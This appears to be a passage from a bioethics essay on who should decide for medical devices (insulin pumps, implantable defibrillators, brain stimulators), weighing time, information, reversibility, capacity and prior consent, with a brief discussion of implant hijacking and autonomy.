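None of the four rules suits every device, so it makes more sense to ask what each decision requires. Five criteria cover most of what matters: how much time there is, who has better information, whether a mistake can be reversed, whether the person has the capacity to decide, and what they agreed to beforehand.

| Criterion | Insulin dose | Defibrillator shock | Change in brain stimulation |
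|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually minutes to hours | Seconds to about a minute | Less than a second to several minutes |
| Better information | The user, about food and exercise; the sensor, about glucose overnight | The device, about the heart rhythm; the wearer, about being awake | The patient, about how they feel; sometimes the family, about mania |
| Reversibility | A short pause is; a delivered dose isn't | Neither a shock nor a death is | The current is; debts and broken relationships may not be |
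| Capacity | Usually present, except during a severe low | Lost within seconds in ventricular fibrillation | The treatment itself may affect it |
| Prior consent | To the system and its settings | To automatic shocks, until the patient withdraws it | To the treatment, but seldom to a change in mood |

A person who asks for 6 units of insulin may know about a coming meal, which favors giving the dose, but nobody can take the insulin back if the meal doesn't come, which favors limiting it. A filter that prompts the user about food is a good solution for most requests. Making its limit absolute could backfire, because a determined user can inject the other 2.4 units with a pen, and the controller would have no record of them. It may be safer to let an adult with capacity exceed the limit after a clear warning.

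There are usually only seconds to decide on a shock and the wearer lacks capacity, which favours leaving the decision to the controller. These reasons no longer hold when the wearer is awake in a rhythm that can still turn lethal. The wearer then has capacity and knows they are conscious, but refusing the shock could be fatal. A patient's earlier decision can also outweigh everything else. If a dying patient has asked for the shocks to stop but nobody has reprogrammed the ICD, a shock is wrong even when the rhythm is lethal, the patient is unconscious and there are only seconds to act.

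Brain stimulation produces the deepest disagreement. The current is easy to turn back down, which is a reason to let patients experiment, but a manic patient may not want to turn it down. A change made without a patient's consent could also improve their capacity to make decisions. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) discuss hackers who take over an implant, and ask whether outside control can undermine autonomy even when it makes a patient more competent. If a stranger improved a patient's judgement by secretly adjusting her stimulator, she would still have good reason to be angry.

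Time, information and reversibility help show who is likely to choose well, while capacity and prior consent bear on who has the right to choose. A competent person's right to refuse treatment should normally take priority, even if the controller has better information. A person has a weaker claim to more treatment, so a device can reasonably make it easier to stop a dose than to increase one.
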